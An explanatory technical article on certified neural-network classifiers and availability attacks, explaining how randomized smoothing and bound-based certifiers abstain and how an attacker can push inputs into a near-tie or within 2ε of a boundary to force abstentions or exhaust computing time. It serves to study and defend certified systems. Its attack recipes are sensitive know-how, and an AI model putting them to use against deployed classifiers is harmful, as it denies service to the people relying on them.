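# Abstention and availability attacks on certified classifiers

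## What is a certified classifier, and when does it decline to answer?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A certified classifier comes with a procedure that can prove, for some inputs, that no small change to the input would alter the answer. When the procedure finds no proof, or when no class clearly wins, the classifier may abstain, which means it returns no class and the surrounding system uses a fallback, such as a simpler model, a slower check, a human reviewer or a safe stop. Abstention keeps doubtful answers out of the system, but an attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to cause an abstention. An availability attack aims to stop a system from giving usable answers, rather than to make it give wrong ones.

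Certification was developed because a change too small for a person to notice can flip a neural network's answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Many early defences were heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Testing a network with attacks can reveal adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist.

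A certificate is a proof, either exact or holding with a stated probability, that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a given distance of the one tested. That distance is called the certified radius, and the procedure that tries to produce the proof is called the certifier. For images, the usual measure is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by its full range, or 1,000 pixels to change by about 3% of the range each. A certificate proves only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a wrong answer can also have a valid certificate.

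### Randomized smoothing

Most abstention thresholds in this field come from randomized smoothing, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes as the most widely used probabilistic method of certification. It starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier. To classify an image, the method makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy. The base classifier labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. A class's vote share is the fraction of noisy copies that receive its label.

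The reason this yields a proof is that two nearby images produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud shifts by the same small amount, most of the noisy copies remain about as likely as before, and the vote shares cannot move far. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far. With two classes, if the winning class has vote share p, the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius

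R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 84% gives a radius of about 0.5, a share of 60% gives about 0.13, and an even split gives 0.

The proof asks for the worst base classifier consistent with the evidence. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a vector δ of length ‖δ‖. Nothing is known about the base classifier except that it gives the winning class a share p of the votes at the original image. Among all base classifiers that fit this description, the one that loses the most votes under the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. (The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the most powerful statistical test.) After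 the shift, this worst case leaves the winning class with a vote share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The class still wins if its worst-case vote share exceeds one half, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, a shift of 0.3 lowers the vote share to about 65% at worst, and a shift of 0.5 can lower it to about 50%. Cohen and colleagues proved that no radius larger than σΦ⁻¹(p) can be certified from the vote share alone.

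With more than two classes, the certified radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the share of the leading class and p_B is the share of the runner-up. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Neither formula requires assumptions about the base classifier's architecture or training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, and it allows smoothing to work on networks far too large for other methods.

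More noise increases every radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00. But the noisier classifier certified 12% of the images correctly at a radius of 3.0, while the other certified none.

### Where PREDICT and CERTIFY abstain

An idealised smoothed classifier has an answer for every input, apart from exact ties. But nobody can compute the true vote shares of a neural network under Gaussian noise, so practitioners estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The classifier abstains when the estimated shares are too close to identify a winner. Cohen and colleagues provided two procedures for this, PREDICT and CERTIFY, which remain in use. For example, Sun and colleagues run both twice per image, once to choose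 a noise level and once to classify.

PREDICT returns a class and no radius. It takes a number of noisy copies n and a tolerated error probability α, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw n noisy copies and count the base classifier's votes for each class.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
3. Compute how surprising a split at least as lopsided as n_A to n_B would be if the two classes were really tied, each taking a vote with probability one half. This is a two-sided binomial test, and the result is its p-value.
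4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

PREDICT abstains only in its last step. It guarantees that the probability of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's true choice is at most α. That choice may itself be wrong, and PREDICT does not protect against that.

With two classes and α = 0.001, the value Cohen and colleagues used, PREDICT abstains when 100 votes split 66 to 34 (p ≈ 0.0018) and answers when they split 67 to 33 (p ≈ 0.0009). The leading class needs at least 553 votes out of 1,000, or 5,166 out of 10,000. The table lists these thresholds alongside the results that Cohen and colleagues report for unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25.

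| Noisy copies | Votes needed, two classes | Vote share needed | Abstained on ImageNet | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67% | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 55.3% | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 51.7% | 1% | 69% | 30% |

The required share falls towards one half as the number of copies grows, so PREDICT abstains less often. Consider an image whose true vote share is 60%. With 100 copies, PREDICT abstains about nine times in ten, because the image rarely gets the 67 votes it needs. With 1,000 copies, it almost always answers. More copies also take more time. Cohen and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction at 100 copies and 15 seconds at 10,000. That increase lowered the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those points became correct answers, while 7 became wrong ones. On ordinary data, then, a PREDICT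 abstention more often than not prevents a wrong answer.

CERTIFY's task is harder because it must return a radius as well as a class. It first picks a candidate class using a small pilot sample (100 copies in Cohen and colleagues' experiments), then measures that class's vote share on a much larger fresh sample (100,000 copies). The second sample must be fresh because a class that comes out on top in one draw tends to have an inflated share in that draw.

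CERTIFY uses the large sample to compute a lower bound on the true vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact bound for yes-or-no counts. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes pairing a small pilot sample with a large one as typical. If the lower bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains, and there is no radius to report at the chosen confidence level, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out.

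At α = 0.001 the bound exceeds one half once the candidate class receives about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes, so a true near-tie causes CERTIFY to abstain, as it does PREDICT. CERTIFY can also abstain because the pilot sample picked the wrong candidate, whose share in the large sample will usually be under one half, or because the vote is spread over many classes. It treats all the other votes as if they went to a single rival, so the candidate needs an absolute majority, whereas PREDICT compares only the top two classes. If a class gets 40 votes in 100 and its nearest rival gets 12, PREDICT answers, since a 40 to 12 split is very unlikely under a tie, but CERTIFY abstains on an image with those shares however many copies it samples. Cohen and colleagues accept this simplification because, in their experience, most of the remaining votes tend to go to one runner-up.

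The sample size also caps the radius. Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 1.5σ with 100. The classifier with σ = 0.25 therefore certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, because 3.8σ is only about 0.95.

Even without an attacker, how often smoothing abstains depends heavily on how well the noise suits the data. The 1% figure for ImageNet is a favourable case. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that classify network traffic as benign or hostile. On one standard dataset, with LLaMA3-8B and σ = 0.25, ordinary Gaussian smoothing abstained on 68% of the samples. Noise adapted to the traffic and the expected threat cut that to 8%. This reduction accounted for most of the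 gain in certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

The designer can also choose the threshold. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a scheme by Fischer and colleagues for models that label every pixel of an image. The designer sets a threshold τ of at least one half, and the model abstains on any pixel whose leading class has a vote share of τ or less. Raising τ increases the certified radius for the remaining pixels but leaves more of the image unlabeled.

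A low abstention rate on ordinary data does not guarantee a low rate on inputs chosen by an attacker. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary could force their PREDICT procedure to abstain at a high rate.

### Deterministic certifiers

Smoothing certificates hold with high probability, while deterministic certifiers analyze the network's arithmetic to give certificates that hold with certainty. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A bound-based certifier tracks the whole set of permitted inputs around the tested input through the network, layer by layer, to compute a lower and an upper bound on each score. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, no permitted change to the input can change the prediction, so the prediction is certified.

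The bounds are usually loose. Suppose x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, class A's score is x + 1, and class B's score is x. Class A always wins by exactly 1. But a certifier that bounds each score separately gets 0 to 2 for A and −1 to 1 for B. These ranges overlap, so the certifier fails even though the input is robust, because its method does not account for the two scores rising and falling together.

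Better certifiers keep each bound as a linear function of the input and would solve this toy case, but they have the same problem at the network's non-linear units. The common ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. When the permitted inputs can push a unit to either side of zero, the certifier replaces the function with a region between two straight lines. This region includes values that the unit can never produce, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, and the slack accumulates through the layers.

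Another family of certification methods uses Lipschitz bounds. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change, so moving the input by a distance d changes each score by at most Ld. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m, no move shorter than m/(2L) can reverse their order. A single constant for the whole network has to cover its steepest region, so the certified radius m/(2L) is too small wherever the network is flatter.

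Both families are sound but incomplete. A sound certifier never issues a false certificate. A complete certifier also settles every case, so a failure to certify means an adversarial example exists. Complete methods are available for small networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still found that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models. For most networks of practical size, a failed certificate is therefore inconclusive. An adversarial example may exist near the input, or the bounds may be loose.

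Smoothing is incomplete as well. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the radius certified by the formula can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their experiments suggest that the certified radius is also somewhat smaller than the true radius for ordinary networks. When they attacked certified ImageNet images, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of them and within twice the radius for 53%, though a stronger attack might have found more.

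### Offline and run-time certification

The effect of an inconclusive result depends on when the certifier runs. In offline certification, the developer runs it on a test set before deployment and reports the share of inputs that it certifies. A failure lowers that share but leaves no user without an answer. In run-time certification, the system runs the certifier on every live input and answers only when certification succeeds. Each failure is then an abstention, which the fallback has to handle. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) draws this distinction, calling run-time certification "online", and observes that earlier work had said little about how a system should handle abstentions.

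Offline results are averages over a test set, and they carry over to deployment only if the live inputs resemble that set, which an attacker has reason to prevent. Run-time certification avoids this problem by checking the input actually received. Suppose the system certifies that input out to a distance ε. If an attacker produced it by altering a clean input by less than ε, then the clean input lies inside the certified region, and the classifier would have given it the same answer. A successful check therefore guarantees that any alteration smaller than ε did not change the answer. It does not rule out tampering, although Lorenz and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input.

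This requires a certified radius of at least ε, which is stricter than what CERTIFY requires on its own. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 needs a lower bound on the vote share of about 97.7%, rather than just above 50%. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, CERTIFY at that noise level returned the correct class for 67% of a sample of 500 images, but with a radius above 0.5 for only 49%. A run-time system that required a radius of 0.5 would abstain on the 18% of images that CERTIFY classified correctly with a smaller radius, even though none of them was under attack. It would also be slow. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on 2019 hardware, which partly explains why most published smoothing results are offline.

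### Integrity and availability

In computer security, integrity means that a system performs its task correctly even under attack, and availability means that its users can get timely and reliable service from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants, and an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's access to the service. A doctored speed limit sign causes an integrity failure if a car's camera misreads the limit, and an availability failure if the system declines to read the sign at all.

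Run-time certification moves risk from integrity to availability. Suppose an attacker alters a correctly classified input by less than ε. If the system certifies the altered input out to ε, its answer matches the correct answer it gives on the clean input. Otherwise, it abstains. The only harm the attacker can cause is therefore an abstention, except with the small probability α that a smoothing certificate is false. Lorenz and colleagues make the same point at the system level, noting that certifying predictions protects a model's integrity but requires the designer to let the model abstain, which lowers its availability.

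For many applications this is a good exchange, since a missing answer is often easier to deal with than a wrong one. Its value depends on how often the classifier abstains and what the fallback can handle. The published version of *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) distinguishes "naturally occurring abstains", like the ones measured above, from abstentions that an adversary triggers on purpose. A designer can measure the natural rate on a test set and plan for it, but the attacker controls the deliberate rate, within whatever limits the classifier imposes. NIST's taxonomy does not yet have an obvious place for the simplest version of such an attack. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning and queries that waste energy or time as routes to an availability breakdown, but classifies small changes to live inputs as integrity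 attacks, which cause wrong answers.

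## How can an attacker make a smoothed classifier abstain?

A small change to a live input can make PREDICT abstain even inside a radius that a valid certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues warned of this weakness. Suppose an image has a certified radius R. An attacker moves the image by slightly less than R, in a direction that takes votes from the leading class, until that class has just over half of the votes and its rival has just under half. The leading class is still ahead, so the certificate is still true. But PREDICT cannot distinguish this small lead from a tie using a finite sample of noisy copies, so it abstains on most attempts.

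This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the ideal smoothed classifier and holds even if the leading class is only slightly ahead. PREDICT works from a sample of noisy copies. Within the radius, an attacker can make it return a different class with probability at most α, but neither the theorem nor PREDICT's own guarantee limits how often it abstains. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, object more generally that the certificate covers a theoretical classifier that nobody can run. The sampled version gives random outputs at the boundary between two classes, even with many noisy copies.

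### The assured-answer distance

The proof of the theorem also shows how far an input can move before answers become unreliable. Let p be the leading class's vote share at the clean image, d the length of the shift, and q the share that a class needs for PREDICT to answer 99% of the time. Answers stay reliable as long as the worst-case share after the shift is at least q:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) ≥ q.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and rearranging gives

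d ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The right-hand side is the assured-answer distance, which equals the certified radius when q is one half. The assured-answer distance is therefore shorter than the certified radius by σΦ⁻¹(q) for every image, whatever its p. Each certified radius has a shell of that thickness just inside it, where the certificate holds but an answer is not assured.

The share q is higher than PREDICT's voting threshold because vote counts fluctuate. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and two classes, the threshold is 67 votes, but a class with a true share of 67% gets that many only about half the time. For the class to reach 67 votes 99% of the time, its true share q must be about 76.7%. With 10,000 copies, q is about 52.8%. Extra classes do not raise these figures because they only split the opposing votes.

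For σ = 0.25 and an image with p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius R is about 0.58. With 100 copies, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 0.73 and the assured-answer distance is 0.25 × (2.33 − 0.73), or about 0.40. With 10,000 copies, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 0.07 and the distance is about 0.56. The shell takes up 31% of the certified radius with 100 copies and 3% with 10,000.

Images with a lower p lose the assurance of an answer over a larger share of their certified radius. At p = 0.84 the certified radius is about 0.25, but with 100 copies an answer is assured only within about 0.07. If p is below 0.767, an answer isn't assured at any distance with 100 copies, because PREDICT abstains more than 1% of the time even without an attack.

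### A case where the bound is exact

A linear base classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, reaches the worst case in the vote-share formula. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing doesn't change its predictions and that the certified radius R equals the distance to the boundary. A noisy copy of the image crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it at least R towards the boundary, so the vote share is Φ(R/σ). If an attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards the boundary, the remaining distance is R − d and the share falls to Φ((R − d)/σ). Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p), this equals the worst-case share, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

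The table applies it to the same example, with σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and α = 0.001. The last three columns give the probability that PREDICT abstains, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Distance moved | Vote share left | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 76.6% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 70.1% | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 62.8% | 78% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
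| 0.55 | 55.0% | 99% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 0.57 | 51.8% | 99.8% | 98% | 35% |
| 0.58 | 50.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Every row lies within the certified radius, and the unsmoothed linear classifier would classify them all correctly, so the abstentions come entirely from sampling.

Forcing an abstention also takes a smaller change than forcing a wrong answer. With 100 copies, a change of 0.55 makes PREDICT abstain 99% of the time. Making it return the wrong class that often takes a change of 0.76, because the attacker must move the image about 0.18 past the boundary to give that class the required 76.7% share.

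Neural networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so their vote shares may fall more slowly than the formula allows. The defender is guaranteed an answer within the assured-answer distance, but an attacker may have to go further than that to force an abstention.

### The margin certificate

Cohen and colleagues suggest addressing forced abstention by proving a variant of the theorem that certifies a radius within which the leading class stays ahead by some margin, but they do not work it out. With two classes, the assured-answer distance gives this radius, since a share of q means a lead of 2q − 1. To answer reliably, PREDICT needs a lead of about 53 percentage points with 100 copies and about 6 points with 10,000.

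With more classes, the bounds come from the proof of the original theorem. After a shift of length d, the worst-case formula still bounds the leader's share from below, and any rival's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The margin certificate extends to the largest d at which the difference between these two bounds still meets the required margin. That d has no simple formula, but the difference shrinks as d grows, so the defender can find it by binary search. In practice the defender would replace p_A with the lower bound that CERTIFY computes and p_B with a matching upper bound.

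Kumar, Levine and colleagues published a certificate of this kind for a different purpose in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They wanted a smoothed classifier to report its confidence, so they averaged the base classifier's confidence scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Their certificate gives a radius within which a class's average score, or its lead over the other classes, stays above a chosen threshold. The simpler of their two bounds is the formula above, with the average score in place of the vote share.

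Their stronger bound uses the whole distribution of scores. Suppose every noisy copy gives the leading class a score of 0.55. The simple bound uses only the average, so it has to allow for 55% of the copies scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. It therefore certifies that the average stays above one half only within 0.13σ. But if the score is 0.55 everywhere the noise can reach, no shift can lower the average, and the true radius is infinite. PREDICT cannot benefit as it stands, because a vote is a score of 0 or 1 and the distribution of votes contains no information beyond their average. To get the larger radius, a designer would have to replace the vote count with a test on average scores.

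### How attackers find these points

An attacker with a copy of the network can use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the network's scores. Attacking the base classifier alone may not be enough. In one example from Maho and colleagues, an attack that had just reached the base classifier's boundary would have had to go about 4.0 further along the same line to reach the smoothed classifier's boundary. Vote counts change in jumps, which makes them hard to attack directly, so attackers usually work with the scores behind the votes.

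Cohen and colleagues describe a simple attack. Each step draws 1,000 noisy copies of the image, adds up the gradients of the network's loss on the correct class, and moves the image by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the image leaves the permitted radius, the attack pulls it back to the edge. Twenty steps take 20,000 gradient computations per image. Cohen and colleagues note that this loss is only a proxy for the vote shares an attacker cares about, and that effective attacks on smoothing are outside the scope of their paper.

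A later attack, from *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses the certificates to decide how far to move the image at each step. While the image still belongs to its original class, the attack shrinks the gap between the two leading classes. If the certified radius at the current point is r, no class change lies within r, so the next step can safely be longer than r. Once the class changes, the attack moves back towards the original image, using certificates for the wrong class to determine how far it can go while keeping the image misclassified. The attacker needs to know the noise level, though an approximate value also helps.

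The first stage is very close to an attack on availability, because the quantity it minimises reaches zero at a tie. Cullen and colleagues still count an attack as successful only if the wrong class wins with a certified radius above zero. They reject points on the boundary because a zero radius "would likely trigger further inspection", which is what an attacker trying to overload the inspectors wants.

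Other attackers see only the class that the system returns. Maho and colleagues tested three such black-box attacks, called HSJA, SurFree and RayS. All three locate the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the distance between a point with the original class and a point with a different one. To find a closer boundary point, HSJA then estimates which way the boundary faces by submitting many slightly altered images, SurFree uses a geometric approximation of the boundary, and RayS searches along rays from the original image.

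An attacker seeking abstentions could stop as soon as one of these searches found a boundary point close enough to the original image. If the system used PREDICT, its abstentions might help the search, since each one would show that the image was near a boundary. The queries also use a lot of the defender's compute. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, an attack that submits 2,000 images makes the defender run the base classifier 200,000 times.

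### What published tests measured

None of these tests measured forced abstention. Cohen and colleagues used a gradient attack to look for changes of class, and Cullen and colleagues looked for them with their own attack on the image benchmarks MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues' attack reduced the median size of the change to the image by more than 10% compared with other attacks. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, its success rate was relatively low, but it still found the smallest change for 54% of the images that could be attacked.

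Maho and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. Their attacks needed changes at least 30 times the certified radii. Their classifier took a simple majority vote over the noisy copies, so it could not abstain.

Related work also leaves out attacks designed to cause abstention. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines an attack on a smoothed classifier as a change of class, and measures its strength by the certified radius of the wrong answer. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that its attack needed larger changes and about twice as many queries when the network was trained on noisy images, but this attack was also designed to cause a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) compares abstention rates during certification, but it uses attacks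 to train its classifiers, not to make them abstain. *Robust Privacy* turns abstention off in its privacy attack experiments, since an attack could otherwise fail just because the model abstained.

The tests still give some indirect evidence. As an image gradually changes, its noisy copies change with it, so the vote shares vary continuously. If one class leads at the original image and another at the altered one, the top two classes must be tied somewhere on the straight line between them, and PREDICT almost always abstains at a tie. So whenever an attack changed the class, a smaller change to the image would have forced an abstention. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an attacker could have made PREDICT abstain on at least 17% of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and on at least 53% within twice the radius. The true rates are probably higher, because the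 attack was simple. But nobody appears to have measured how often an attacker can force an abstention inside the certified radius, which is where the original warning applies.

The much larger distances in the experiments by Maho and colleagues are weaker evidence of safety. Their attackers could not see inside the network, and an attacker with a copy of it should need a much smaller change. The experiments also used noise levels of 0.05 and 0.15 on the standard network, where certified radii are small.

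### More samples help, up to a point

A defender can shrink the shell by sampling more copies. At α = 0.001 its thickness is roughly 7σ/√n, where n is the number of copies. With σ = 0.25 that is about 0.18 for 100 copies, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. Making the shell ten times thinner takes a hundred times as many copies and about a hundred times the computing time. Accepting more errors by raising α tenfold, to 0.01, makes the shell only about an eighth thinner.

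Using more copies also cannot extend the assured-answer distance beyond the certified radius R. PREDICT abstains at an exact tie regardless of sample size, and in the linear example the tie lies at R. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 forces the attacker to move the image by about 0.57 instead of 0.47 to cause an abstention half the time. To force the attacker to move the image further than R, the defender needs a larger certified radius.

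Maho and colleagues found that their majority-vote classifier resisted all three attacks better with fewer copies, because its answers near the boundary became more random and caused errors in the attacks' binary searches. They conclude that a small number of copies is enough for a practical defence. But if a classifier can abstain, using few copies also thickens the shell around the boundary where it does so.

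If PREDICT abstains and the system reruns it on fresh samples until it returns an answer, the chance of a wrong answer rises above the error allowance α. Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a test with a fixed sample size uses up all of α on the first run.

### Near-ties as an attack on computing time

Voráček instead lets the sample size depend on the input. After each noisy copy, or at set intervals, the procedure updates a range for the true vote share. The ranges form a "confidence sequence", which means that with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true share. The procedure can therefore stop as soon as the answer is clear, or continue if it is not, while keeping its error probability within α.

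This saves a lot of computation on ordinary images. In Voráček's tests, deciding whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiably robust at a radius of 0.5 took an average of 531 copies, compared with the usual fixed budget of 100,000. An earlier adaptive scheme by Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 on average. It tries 100 copies, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000, and abstains if the last attempt fails.

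The savings come from easy images, but an attacker can supply hard ones. The number of copies needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true share and the threshold. In Voráček's measurements, narrowing the range to a width of 0.03 took about 21,000 copies, while a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000. At α = 0.001, the best possible sequential test needs an average of about 11 copies to distinguish a 99% share from a tie, about 35,000 for a 51% share and about 3.5 million for 50.1%. In the linear example, moving the image by 0.575 is enough to lower the share from 99% to 51%.

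At an exact tie, a confidence sequence without a limit would run forever at least 99.9% of the time. Any real system needs a limit, so the attacker can make it run to that limit and then abstain. In Voráček's test of the scheme by Horváth and colleagues, an image that reaches the last stage takes about 60 times as much computation as the average image. If such images made up 1% of the traffic, they would raise total computation by about 60%. This estimate is calculated from published averages and assumes that the attacker can get close enough to the threshold.

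The adaptive scheme in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives more noisy copies to clear wins than to near-ties. It chooses the sample size to limit how much certified radius is lost compared with a full budget, and the radius is most sensitive to sampling error when the vote share is close to 100%. In one example, an image with a 99% share gets 65,000 copies and one with a 51% share gets 35,000. If an image's radius would be smaller than the permitted loss even with the full budget, the scheme assigns it no copies beyond the pilot sample. A manufactured near-tie therefore takes little computation, but the classifier is still likely to abstain on it.

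### Recent attempts to cut the cost

The number of samples needed for certification is still a problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* estimates that tight certificates typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, and describes this as prohibitive for small devices that cannot process many copies in parallel. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives approximations of how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples, and applies them to models that process images and text. Such estimates help a defender choose a sample size for ordinary inputs, but an attacker can still move an input towards a point where that sample size is too small.

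Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, remove sampling from deployment. They calculate that the standard method would need over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor to certify the 50,000 images of an ImageNet test set. They instead train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. On a separate set of images, they measure how far the surrogate tends to overestimate the leading share, and they subtract a fixed correction from all later predictions. If the corrected share is above one half, the system returns a class and a radius. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of standard sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the surrogate had saved as much computation as its training required.

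Because every input takes the same amount of computation, an attacker can no longer use near-ties to waste computing time. However, the guarantee assumes that live inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to set the correction, and an attacker's inputs may not. The surrogate is also an ordinary network without noise on its input, so the bound on how fast vote shares can fall does not apply to its predictions. A change much smaller than the assured-answer distance might therefore push the corrected share below one half and leave the input without a certificate.

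## Why can a run-time robustness check be made to fail on a correct answer?

Even without sampling error, an attacker can force an exact, deterministic certifier to abstain when it runs on live inputs. The certifier tests the input that arrives, which the attacker may already have moved closer to a decision boundary. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that every defence based on such a check is vulnerable. In a degradation attack, an attacker limited to changes of size ε cannot alter the answer, but can make the system reject inputs that it would otherwise have classified correctly. The paper demonstrates the attack against the leading certified defences of the time. Mangal, a co-author, writes in *Research Statement* that attackers can use run-time checks to "drastically reduce model utility".

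### One boundary on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and a classifier returns class A for positive numbers and class B for negative ones, so its decision boundary is at 0. The system has to withstand changes of up to ε = 1, so it runs a certifier on each input and answers only if every number within 1 of that input has the same class. A perfect certifier passes exactly the inputs more than 1 from the boundary.

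An input at 1.5 passes the check because every number from 0.5 to 2.5 is positive. If an attacker moves it to 0.5, the classifier still correctly assigns it to class A, but the check now covers the numbers from −0.5 to 1.5. Some of these are negative, so the system abstains. A move of 0.5, half the attacker's allowance, would have been enough. For an input at 1.05, a move of 0.05 is enough.

An input at 2.5 is safe because the attacker can push it no closer than 1.5, where the check still passes. The table shows the worst an attacker can do to a correctly classified input, with and without the check.

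| Distance of clean input from boundary | Clean input, with check | Attacked input, no check | Attacked input, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ε | Abstention | Wrong answer | Abstention |
| Between ε and 2ε | Correct answer | Correct answer | Abstention |
| More than 2ε | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |

For inputs less than ε from the boundary, the check replaces possible wrong answers with abstentions, as intended. For inputs between ε and 2ε away, it prevents no errors, because the attacker cannot move them across the boundary, but it lets the attacker force an abstention. Whether the check is worth having under attack depends on how many inputs fall in each range and how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

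### The 2ε rule

The same reasoning works for images, with a distance such as ℓ2 in place of distance along the line. Call an input robust at a distance s if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within s of it. If a clean input x is robust at 2ε, then no change of size ε or less can make a complete certifier fail at ε. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let x′ be the altered input, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The check at x′ considers every point z with ‖z − x′‖ ≤ ε.
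2. By the triangle inequality, ‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2ε.
3. Since x is robust at 2ε, every such z has the same class as x, and so does x′. The check passes, and the system gives the same answer as it would on x.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose some point z within 2ε of x has a different class from x. The midpoint between x and z lies within ε of both, so a check there covers two points with different classes, and no sound certifier can pass it.

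An attacker can run any standard search for adversarial examples with a limit of 2ε instead of ε, then apply half of the change it finds. If the clean input is robust at ε, the classifier still assigns the altered input to the correct class, but the system abstains. The attacker needs a way to find adversarial examples for the classifier, but no knowledge of the certifier. When the inputs are images, the altered input is also a valid image, apart from the rounding of pixel values.

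The size of the attack can differ from the check's radius. If the system checks robustness at radius r and the attacker can move the input by d, the same proof shows that an input robust at r + d always gets an answer. A larger attack can therefore make the check fail on inputs further from the boundary, and a designer who prepares for changes of size ε has no guarantee against an attacker who uses 1.5ε.

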